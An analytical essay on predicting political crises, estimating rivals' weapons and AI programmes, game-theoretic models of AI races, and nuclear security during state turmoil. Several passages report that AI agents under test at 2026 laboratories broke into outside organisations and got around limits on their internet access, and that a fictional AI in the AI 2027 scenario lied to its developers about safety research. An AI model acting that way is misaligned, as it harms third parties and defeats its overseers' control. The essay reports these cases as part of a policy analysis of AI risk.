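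In a hypothetical town of 100 people, one person will protest alone and two will join once two others are protesting. The other 97 each have a different threshold for joining, from three protesters up to 99. The first protester stays alone, and the town looks loyal. Then a rise in bread prices makes one of the two slightly angrier, so that she will join a single protester. Her joining brings in the third person, then the fourth, and eventually the whole town. An observer who had interviewed everyone the day before would probably have noticed nothing, and the townspeople did not know one another's thresholds.

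Revolutions are hard to predict, though they look inevitable afterwards, when people talk about grievances they used to hide. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported disorders but "nothing serious".

Researchers can measure some of this hidden discontent. For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick asked people directly about the Communist Party, and more than 90% said they supported it. They also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal a view on any single statement. By comparing answers to lists with and without a statement about the party, they estimated its support at between 50% and 70%. This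 suggests that many Chinese people hide their views, but the survey didn't measure how many others would have to protest before they joined in.

Kuran's theory is weak as a forecasting tool because it can explain almost any surprise afterwards but can't identify the next government to fall. It gives no way to distinguish a secure government from one that looks secure but is close to collapse.

### Iran, the Soviet Union and China

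Two years before the Shah of Iran fled in January 1979, State Department analysts expected "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s", as Byrne (2019) reports in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*. In August 1978, after months of demonstrations, the CIA still judged that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation, according to Lim, in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*. That month, American agencies drafted an estimate titled "Iran: Continuity Through 1985", which they never issued. A CIA review, *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report on Intelligence Judgments* (1984), found that the agencies had not considered the Shah's fall until late November. Even then, they thought a military government was more likely to replace him than a religious one.

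Some of this was avoidable. The Americans relied heavily on the Shah's secret police for information, and they didn't know that he had cancer. Byrne shows that diplomats in Tehran had described the religious opposition in detail, but often in low-priority reports that senior officials never saw. Better intelligence would probably have brought a warning some months earlier. It could hardly have provided a date for the Shah's fall, since even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive.

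American intelligence did better on the Soviet Union, though many people remember it as a failure. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's charge that the CIA had failed in its "defining mission". Berkowitz (2008) disagrees in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*. He once worked for the agency, but the documents he cites support much of his case. Analysts had described the Soviet economic slowdown since the 1970s. In April 1991 they warned that hardliners might attempt a coup, and the president's daily briefing repeated the warning on 17 August, the day before the plotters acted.

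Forecasters also had trouble dating the Soviet collapse. In 1985 American agencies expected no threat to the Kremlin's control over the next five years, and the Soviet state collapsed in six. President George H. W. Bush recalled that even the warning before the August 1991 coup contained no specific information on what might happen or when. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader whom the plotters detained, didn't know either. Berkowitz thinks that a more ruthless leader might have kept the country together for another 10 or 15 years. The dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted the collapse in *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, but his date was seven years too early and he expected a war with China to be the cause.

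People have predicted China's collapse more often, and so far they have always been wrong. In 1995 Goldstone himself expected a terminal crisis within 10 to 15 years. Gordon Chang's *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001) predicted that the state would fall within five years, perhaps ten, mainly because its banks were full of bad loans. When the ten years were nearly over, Chang moved the date to 2012. In 2015 David Shambaugh, a respected specialist on the Communist Party, wrote that the endgame of its rule had begun, but he gave no date.

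China's survival since 2001 is strong evidence against the more dramatic predictions of collapse, but it can't rule out a small yearly risk. If the state had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving the 25 years after 2001 would be 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. At 10% a year, it would be only 7%.

Forecasters do fairly well when they extend an existing trend, but *Limits of Prediction*, an article published by the CIA, points out that they struggle to foresee a break in it. A crisis large enough to stop a frontier AI programme would almost certainly be such a break.

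### Estimates of rival weapons programmes

Even if analysts foresaw a crisis, they would still have to estimate its effect on the rival's AI work. Analysts have tried for decades to estimate how fast secret weapons programmes were moving, and several of their estimates were off by years.

| Programme | What officials expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | In 1948: most probably by mid-1953 | First test in August 1949 |
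| Chinese nuclear-armed missile | In the mid-1960s: in five years | First test in October 1966 |
| Chinese intercontinental missile | In 1967: in the early 1970s | First full-range test in 1980 |
| Iraqi bomb | Before the 1991 war: in five to ten years | Inspectors found a much more advanced project |
| Iraqi bomb | In 2002: before 2010 | The project had ended in 1991 |

The American estimate of the Soviet bomb programme is particularly relevant because the Americans had heard of trouble inside it. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from July 1948, reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb, but considered five years most likely. The Soviets tested one 14 months later. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes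 declassified documents, says CIA analysts were so occupied with Soviet intentions that they neglected the nuclear work. Eight weeks after the explosion, which took place in Kazakhstan, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) still gave its location only as "somewhere in Siberia".

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, reportedly predicted that China would need five years to build a nuclear-armed missile, but it took two. His estimate may have seemed generous, since both superpowers had needed about 12 years after their first atomic tests. The story comes from a Chinese history that Kulacki translates, and a Chinese historian would have good reason to make the Americans look surprised.

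In 1967 McNamara announced a missile defence system, partly because he expected China to have a few intercontinental missiles in the early 1970s. They came much later, and the Cultural Revolution may be one reason. If so, instability delayed a weapon by years, and the Americans had not allowed for it.

Inspectors who arrived in Iraq after the 1991 war discovered large uranium-enrichment facilities that Western intelligence had missed. With that mistake in mind, American analysts in 2002 took the lack of evidence for a new project as a sign that Iraq was hiding it. Robert Jervis, who had written the CIA's internal study of its failure in Iran, examined the Iranian and Iraqi cases in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He concluded that the inferences about Iraq were reasonable but wrong, and that better methods would mainly have made the analysts less certain.

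Hymans argues that the deeper error is to ask political experts whether a state wants a bomb, but treat how fast it can build one as a purely technical question. He quotes two veterans of the American nuclear programme who thought that any well-industrialised country could succeed in under three years. Such estimates leave out management and domestic politics, so they can't show how much either would slow the work.

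Famous mistakes make intelligence look worse than it is. In 1964 American satellites photographed the tower for China's first atomic test, and the secretary of state announced that a test might be near. But the official estimate that August had put the test after the end of the year, because analysts thought China was short of nuclear material. They couldn't tell from satellite photographs how much uranium its factories had enriched.

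### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Observers of AI have a similar problem. They can test every model a laboratory releases, and run it on their own machines if its weights are public. They can also look for chip imports in customs records, estimate a data centre's power use from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, and follow hiring through job advertisements and online profiles.

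These signs are easy to misread. A data centre's power supply shows roughly how many chips it can run, but not whether they are training a new model or serving customers. A laboratory that advertises many jobs may be growing or replacing staff who left. Customs records miss smuggled and rented chips.

A laboratory's best model is often not yet available to outsiders. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, a delay as long as the present gap between the United States and China. The true gap is smaller than it looks if Chinese laboratories hold their models back longer than American ones do, and larger if the Americans wait longer.

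A secret state project would be even harder to follow. Satellites could probably find a huge new data centre, but a cloud company could lend the army part of an existing one without any visible change. It might be easier to notice that researchers had stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An analyst today who took a similar silence as a sign that research had stalled would be making a serious mistake.

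Even published results are too imprecise to reveal most delays. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2 was three index points either way, or about 2.6 months of progress. Suppose an analyst measures China's position before and after a crisis, each time with that margin. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the change is

√(2.6² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.7 months

A crisis that slowed Chinese laboratories by 30% for a year would delay them by 3.6 months, slightly too little to distinguish from random error. Testing several models from each period would reduce that error, but would not correct the bias if laboratories had started to hold back their best models during the crisis.

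### Why a late model proves little

Laboratories release models late for many reasons. A training run may go wrong, or a company may lack the chips to serve a new model to millions of users. The company may also want more safety tests, be waiting for a regulator, or prefer to improve a model that a competitor has just beaten. In 2025 Meta postponed the largest of its Llama 4 models, reportedly because its engineers could not make it good enough, and the delay was unrelated to any political crisis.

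A late model release is weak evidence of instability when late releases are common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that instability has seriously disrupted a laboratory. Suppose a disrupted laboratory releases its next model late 80% of the time, and an undisturbed one 50% of the time. A late release then raises the chance of disruption from 10% to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 15%. The possible delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 should therefore change an analyst's view of Chinese stability very little, especially as chip controls would explain it more directly.

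A model released on time is weak evidence that instability hasn't slowed a rival's AI development. Like China's hydrogen bomb, the model may be based on work done before the crisis, and experiments for the next model may have stopped.

### How to separate instability from other causes

Companies have much better evidence than outsiders do. Their internal records show when each training run started and stopped, how many chips it used, how many experiments researchers completed each week, and who left. By comparing records from before and during a crisis, an analyst could see whether work slowed because people were missing, managers had changed the plan, or chips had not arrived.

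The analyst would also need similar laboratories that the crisis had missed, much as Waldinger compared German departments that lost scientists with those that did not. Suppose unrest closes offices in Beijing, where Moonshot AI and Z.ai are based, but not in Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Over the next year the Beijing laboratories fall from seven months behind the American frontier to ten, and the Hangzhou laboratories from seven to nine. New export controls hit both cities equally. The effect of the unrest is then

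(10 − 7) − (9 − 7) = 1 month

An observer who looked only at Beijing would have blamed the unrest for all three months.

Real cases would be harder to interpret. Each city has only a few leading laboratories, so one bad training run could produce a one-month difference between the cities. Researchers might also move from Beijing to Hangzhou, which would help Hangzhou's laboratories at the expense of Beijing's and make the unrest look more damaging to China than it was. If the laboratories copied each other's published models, the difference would shrink.

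A crisis that hit the whole country would leave no unaffected Chinese laboratories for comparison, so any estimate of the delay would be largely a guess. Beijing would be unlikely to open the companies' records during such a crisis. Foreign inspectors were able to examine Iraq's nuclear project closely only after Iraq had lost a war, and a government deciding how fast to build AI can't wait that long for evidence.

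## Does a delayed rival make AI development safer?

Suppose a government somehow knew that a crisis had set its rival back by four months. It could use the time to pull further ahead or to develop its own AI more carefully. The delay would improve safety only if the government used it to be more careful.

### What a longer lead could buy

The best-known case for a long lead comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve from roughly human ability to superintelligence, far beyond human ability at almost everything, perhaps within months. Developers would have to find new ways to control these systems while the systems were still changing. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need to pause for six months during this period, or move much of their compute to alignment research, which is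 research on how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead of its rival could slow down to work on safety and still keep a lead, but a country two months ahead could not. He has little hope that a treaty could solve this problem, because each side would be strongly tempted to cheat if a few months' advantage could decide the balance of power.

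By simple arithmetic, a longer American lead leaves more room for a pause. A six-month pause in American development would reduce a seven-month lead over China to one month. If a year of disorder in China had first lengthened the lead to 10.6 months, the same pause would leave 4.6 months. The pause might shorten the lead by less than six months, because Chinese laboratories learn partly by copying American models and would have fewer new ones to copy.

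*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, illustrates the argument with a story. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, discover that their AI has been lying to them about safety research. They can go back to a less capable model or carry on, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice. China is only a few months behind, which makes slowing down look dangerous.

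Anthropic makes a similar argument in its 2026 paper on the contest with China. It expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. It argues that an American lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. But the paper contains no promise to use the lead to slow down, and in its favourable scenario for 2028 the American lead is still growing, whereas slowing down for safety would normally shrink it.

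The argument therefore depends on the leader choosing to use the extra time for safety, a premise its supporters often leave unstated. In *AI 2027*, the executives and officials who decide whether to slow down would also lose power by doing so. A crisis in China would make them less afraid of being overtaken, but they would still want to keep that power.

People also disagree about how much time safety needs. The AI Futures Project now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox, discussing that plan, say alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. A rival's crisis could add three or four months. That would be a useful part of the time needed if Aschenbrenner's six months are enough, but would hardly matter if the work takes a decade.

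### A model of safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

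A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a gap *g*. To win, the follower has to set its own safety below *s* − *g*, where *s* is the leader's safety, so winning is worth at most *s* − *g* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

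*s* − *g* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g* / *e*

The leader also fears a disaster, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower, up to full safety. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 50% |

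A crisis that widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.45 halves the chance of disaster. Reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.4 would also halve it, without the harm of a crisis. But if the follower blames the leader for its troubles and enmity rises to 0.9, the benefit of the wider gap disappears. That could happen if, for example, the United States tightened export controls during a Chinese recession.

The model measures the gap in the same units as safety, and nobody knows how to convert those units into months. Seven months might equal 0.3 or 0.03, so the model offers some evidence about whether a delay would raise or lower the risk, but not by how much.

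The formula also assumes that each team knows the size of the gap. An American laboratory that doesn't notice a Chinese delay has no reason to become more careful, and a delay of 3.6 months would be hard to detect in test scores. But Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about each other's capabilities makes a race more dangerous on average. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops most of its precautions. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

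Good intelligence about a rival in trouble could make the leader more careful, but the same intelligence service might later report that the rival had caught up. The model also assumes that the leader can use its spare capability only to improve safety, whereas a real company could use it to release a better product.

### When the laggard gambles

A rival that falls behind may also take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the research organisation GovAI, models two states whose technical knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. A more powerful version improves its chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both sides. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, if its rival hasn't won by then.

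A simplified version of the laggard's choice explains their main result. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise it loses anyway. Winning is worth 0 to it, losing −*e* and a disaster −1. Deploying is then the better choice when

*e* × (*w* + *d*) > *d*

With an enmity of 0.5 and a 10% chance of disaster, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning gambles, because the left side is 0.15, which is more than 0.10. If a further delay cuts its chance of winning to 5%, the left side falls to 0.075 and the laggard gives up.

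The pattern is similar in the full model, in which the laggard may also catch up. A tie is safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology still has a good chance of success. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, a gap is safer. The leader may also react to a reckless laggard by deploying its technology sooner, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

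A Chinese crisis could therefore raise or lower the risk. An extra delay of three or four months might persuade Beijing that it could no longer win, or it might leave Chinese laboratories desperate but still quite capable. Beijing has less reason to gamble if Kyle Chan is right that it cares more about using AI in factories than about reaching the frontier. It would have far more reason to gamble if it came to see superintelligence as a threat to the government's survival.

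Spending a lead on safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, neither state deploys its most powerful version of the technology when each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but both always deploy it when the chance is below about 17%. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total risk, because both states would start deploying it. When enmity is high, states are more likely to deploy the technology anyway, so the same research is more likely to help.

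Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, ask why a country would speed up at all. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If either country speeds up at the expense of safety, both pay a cost *c*. Two equally careful countries each have a 50% chance of being first, but a careful country facing one that speeds up has a smaller chance, *x*. Speeding up against a careful rival pays when

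(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, the left side is 1.8. If *c* is 1, both countries speed up, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is 3, each would rather stay careful, provided it trusts the other to do the same.

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals. Suppose instead that one leads, with a 90% chance of being first if both are careful and 95% if it alone speeds up. Speeding up then gains the leader only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 and loses it 1, so a large lead removes the incentive to race.

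That changes if the leader believes its rival is already speeding up. The model assigns the same cost *c* whether one country speeds up or both do, so the leader would incur it anyway and might as well improve its chances. A government that answered a domestic crisis with a crash AI programme could therefore restart the race while still far behind. If two reckless programmes are more dangerous than one, as seems likely, the leader has some reason to hold back even then.

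A wider gap is most likely to lower the risk when the leader knows about it and wants to be careful, and the rival is either too far behind to gamble or not very afraid of losing. It is most likely to raise the risk when the rival still has a real chance of winning and is very afraid of losing, or when it blames the leader for its crisis. All these models are heavily simplified, and none shows which description fits the United States and China.

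### What leaders have done with a lead

The Manhattan Project began largely because American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because its original purpose was gone, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan had given the project another purpose, and by then it was hard to stop.

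More recent evidence comes from Anthropic. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's earlier commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omitted this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

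GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasons for moving away from binding commitments. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose its ability to do useful safety research, and less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since doing so could trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the change to upset some people.

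The policy is consistent with the lead-time argument because it makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so a long delay in China might not give it the lead it says it needs.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without any such lead. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had also found that its models had broken into other organisations during tests, and it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its riskier training for several weeks.

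In September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

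These pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time for safety, even with competitors close behind. Serious accidents prompted the pauses, and there is no sign that the size of the lead over China did. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was less than a tenth as long as that lead. The companies might have stopped for longer if China had been two years behind, but alarming incidents seem to have influenced them more than any change in the race.

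Their leaders then asked for a slower pace. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither man offered to slow his own company while the others carried on.

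Later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The United States was about six months ahead at the time. A government that refuses to slow down with that lead may well refuse with a ten-month lead too, though it could conceivably change its mind with a two-year lead.

### Competition between American companies

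The companies in *AI 2027* face "twin arms races", against China and against one another. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, so it has some room to slow down. By early 2026 that gap looked unrealistically large, because several American companies were close to the lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore puts two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain.

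If OpenBrain led its nearest American competitor by one month and stopped development for two, it would lose first place to that company long before China caught up. A company acting alone can stay in first place only if its pause is shorter than its lead over its nearest competitor, wherever that competitor is. Whether China is seven months behind or 11 therefore makes no difference to how long OpenBrain can pause.

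The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same answer if enmity can differ between rivals. Suppose the leading company has a gap of 0.45 over China, with an enmity of 0.6, and a gap of 0.05 over an American competitor, with an enmity of only 0.2. If China were its only rival, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. But the American competitor would undercut any level above 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, so delaying China further would not raise the leader's safety level.

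American companies could avoid this by slowing down together, and they could then use their whole lead over China for safety. But each company would have to trust the others, and not all of them want a slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need one, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Competition law could also make it risky for companies to agree on a pace among themselves.

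A Chinese crisis would most plausibly make American AI safer, probably, if it led the US government to order all American AI companies to slow down. Opponents of regulation often warn that China will overtake the United States, and that warning would be less persuasive if Chinese laboratories were visibly in trouble. Congress or a later president might then accept rules that would have looked too dangerous in a close race. But the same news could also make politicians think that the United States had nearly won and that this was the wrong time to restrain its companies.

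### Losing control of the winning system

Some critics think a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, whoever is ahead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military. If so, a state that lost control of such a system would face something stronger than its own armed forces.

They also think that a decisive advantage makes losing control of AI more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a leader could gain that advantage only if its systems improved extremely fast. Its researchers would then have little time to adapt their methods of control, and racing takes people and compute away from that work.

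Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, calls the competition to build frontier AI a "suicide race" in a passage quoted by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis. In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in this one both sides lose if either finishes.

Aschenbrenner also takes the danger seriously, but he thinks a lead is the best way to deal with it. He disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mainly about whether a state that had raced ahead would stop in time. Mateusz adds that people who favour racing rarely explain what the United States should do with its advantage. The advantage might also be large but not decisive, leaving two heavily armed states in a standoff like the Cold War.

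The argument that the race is self-defeating is weaker if superintelligence is easy to control or arrives slowly. But if it arrives slowly, being first is less of an advantage, so a rival's delay matters less too. The accidents of 2026 are only modest evidence that companies could lose control of something much more powerful, but they happened at leading laboratories in the country that was ahead. The leader builds the most capable systems first, so it will often be the first to encounter a new kind of failure, and delaying its rival doesn't prevent that.

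An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how a rival's delay might still help. Suppose the American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build the system. If a crisis in China cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government would do better to wait.

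But a delay of a few months mostly postpones when China could build such a system. Once China recovered, the chance would return to 20% and the American government would face the same choice again. It would be safer than before only if it had used those months to reduce its own 10%.

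## What happens to dangerous technology when its owner is in crisis?

A crisis that slows a rival's AI development can also weaken its control over the models it already has. No frontier AI programme has yet gone through this, but nuclear programmes have. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan, which all went through political turmoil while they had or were testing nuclear weapons. None of the four is known to have lost a weapon, though some came closer than others.

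### A French bomb in the Sahara

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began a coup in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara. General Jean Thiry led the test team and took orders from Paris, but the base got its supplies through Algiers.

The scientists had postponed the test until 1 May because the device wasn't ready, but de Gaulle now wanted it done as soon as possible. Maurice Challe, one of the rebel generals, knew Thiry and telephoned him. According to a physicist on the project, Challe said, "Refrain from detonating your little bomb, keep it for us." Thiry gave a vague answer and hesitated for about a day. Some troops at the base openly sympathised with the rebels, so the engineers sent out an empty, heavily guarded convoy while one engineer drove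 the core of the bomb to the test tower in a small Citroën.

Thiry set off the device at dawn on 25 April, although strong sand winds would normally have made him wait. The coup had collapsed four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew. The designers had expected an explosion equal to between 6 and 18 kilotons of TNT, but it was only about one kiloton.

Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on France, doubts that the rebels ever came close to having a weapon. They had no plan to capture the base, and the machinery that assembled the device was built into the test tower. At most they could have used the device to pressure Paris. De Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge. But Thiry had to decide which order to obey, and the hurry probably helped spoil the test.

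### Who wanted China's missile test?

China kept its first warheads in Qinghai province, near the factory that made them, under a special unit separate from the missile force. The Cultural Revolution reached the factory in September 1966, when its engineers split into rival factions. In January 1967, a group led by Mao's nephew set out to occupy nuclear sites, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen ordered troops to stop it. The next month, the military commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test base there unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Soldiers in Qinghai's capital killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office from radicals, some of them from the weapons factory. On 5 March, Premier Zhou Enlai put the factory under army control.

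The most disputed event was China's missile test on 27 October 1966. The missile carried a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas from Gansu province to Xinjiang. In the chapter on China, Mark Stokes says that radical calls to speed up the weapons programme inspired the new missile force to carry out the test, and that some people thought it was unauthorised.

Kulacki rejects this. Chinese histories say that on 11 March 1966, two months before the Cultural Revolution began, Zhou chaired the meeting that approved the test. China's bombers were easy to shoot down, so its leaders wanted a missile that could carry a warhead, and they had no way to test one over the ocean. Zhou told the meeting that a failure would be a crime against the Chinese people. Kulacki also points out that Stokes supports his claim only with an extract from Nie's memoirs, which describes a careful decision approved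 by Mao and Zhou.

Kulacki has the better evidence, although a government would prefer a history in which it was in control. If he is right, China took its most frightening nuclear risk of the period because its leaders feared the United States and the Soviet Union, and disorder at home had little to do with it.

The disorder probably affected how China stored its weapons. From 1969 the army moved the main warhead store to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi, and in peacetime it kept most warheads away from the missiles. Stokes thinks the unrest in Qinghai was probably one reason, but fear of a Soviet attack may have been another.

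### Three scares in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union probably came closest to losing nuclear weapons. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, describes three dangerous episodes between January 1990 and mid-1992.

The first incident was in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan, during an outbreak of nationalist violence. A man who said he had been there told Sokov that several bombers were about to fly nuclear weapons to Russia when a crowd of women, children and old men blocked the runway. Trucks full of armed men were reportedly on their way. The commander ordered his bomber's cannon fired into the concrete, closer and closer to the crowd, until people ran and the aircraft could take off. A second source confirmed only the outline of the story. Moscow then withdrew its short-range nuclear weapons from most of the outer republics, probably by the spring of 1991. That withdrawal may have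 mattered more than any later step, because by the autumn Soviet officials no longer felt able to order one from Ukraine or Kazakhstan.

In August 1991, the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev cut off his telephones and took the portable console he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. He was without it for about 73 hours. The chief of the general staff and the defence minister, who was one of the plotters, had the other two consoles, which gained full powers once Gorbachev was out of contact. The plotters put nuclear forces on higher alert, and at an air base in the Far East crews loaded nuclear bombs onto their aircraft. The head of the air force opposed the coup but couldn't stop the order. It is still unclear whether the plotters could have launched a strike without a warning of an incoming attack.

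When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and many officers had to choose which country to serve. In May 1992, the staff of two weapons stores in Ukraine swore loyalty to the new Ukrainian state. Ukraine had warheads but not the codes to arm them. Russian experts thought Ukraine could gain operational control of the weapons within nine months. Ukrainian military experts advised against trying, because the country could not afford the industry needed to maintain a nuclear force. The United States also pressed hard for the weapons to go to Russia and offered aid in return. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

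Sokov gives much of the credit to the soldiers who guarded the weapons, but he also thinks the outcome depended on how powerful the United States was at the time. If a nuclear state broke up today, outside powers might support different sides.

### Uranium in a jar

Nuclear material was easier to steal than a finished weapon. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Inflation had made his salary almost worthless, and he had read that uranium was valuable. Over five months he took 50 to 70 grams at a time, always within the loss that the plant's accounts allowed for, so he must have stolen more than 20 times. He kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony. On his way to look for a buyer, he met some friends at the railway station. Police arrested the friends and found the uranium by accident.

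Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, the closing chapter of the same book, argues that the main cause of nuclear theft is complacency rather than turmoil. The known thefts were of material, not weapons, and in his view none happened during a political crisis. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission had no rules on how private companies should guard weapons-grade material, because it assumed they would look after something so valuable. Hundreds of kilograms of uranium then seemed to be missing from a plant in Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks the plant's senior managers probably took it for Israel.

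Bunn's table of confirmed cases gives some support to the opposite view. It lists 15 deliberate thefts or smuggling attempts between 1993 and 2007, ten of which came to light by the end of 1995, when the former Soviet economies were in collapse. Smirnov's theft is not on the list, but many of the others probably stole for the same reason he did. Bunn is right that no mob stormed a uranium store, but unpaid wages can be a security problem long after a political crisis has passed.

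### Paying scientists to stay at home

The American response began in late 1991, when Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme cost roughly that much each year for two decades, about a thousandth of the American defence budget. It helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. In 1994 a related operation flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan.

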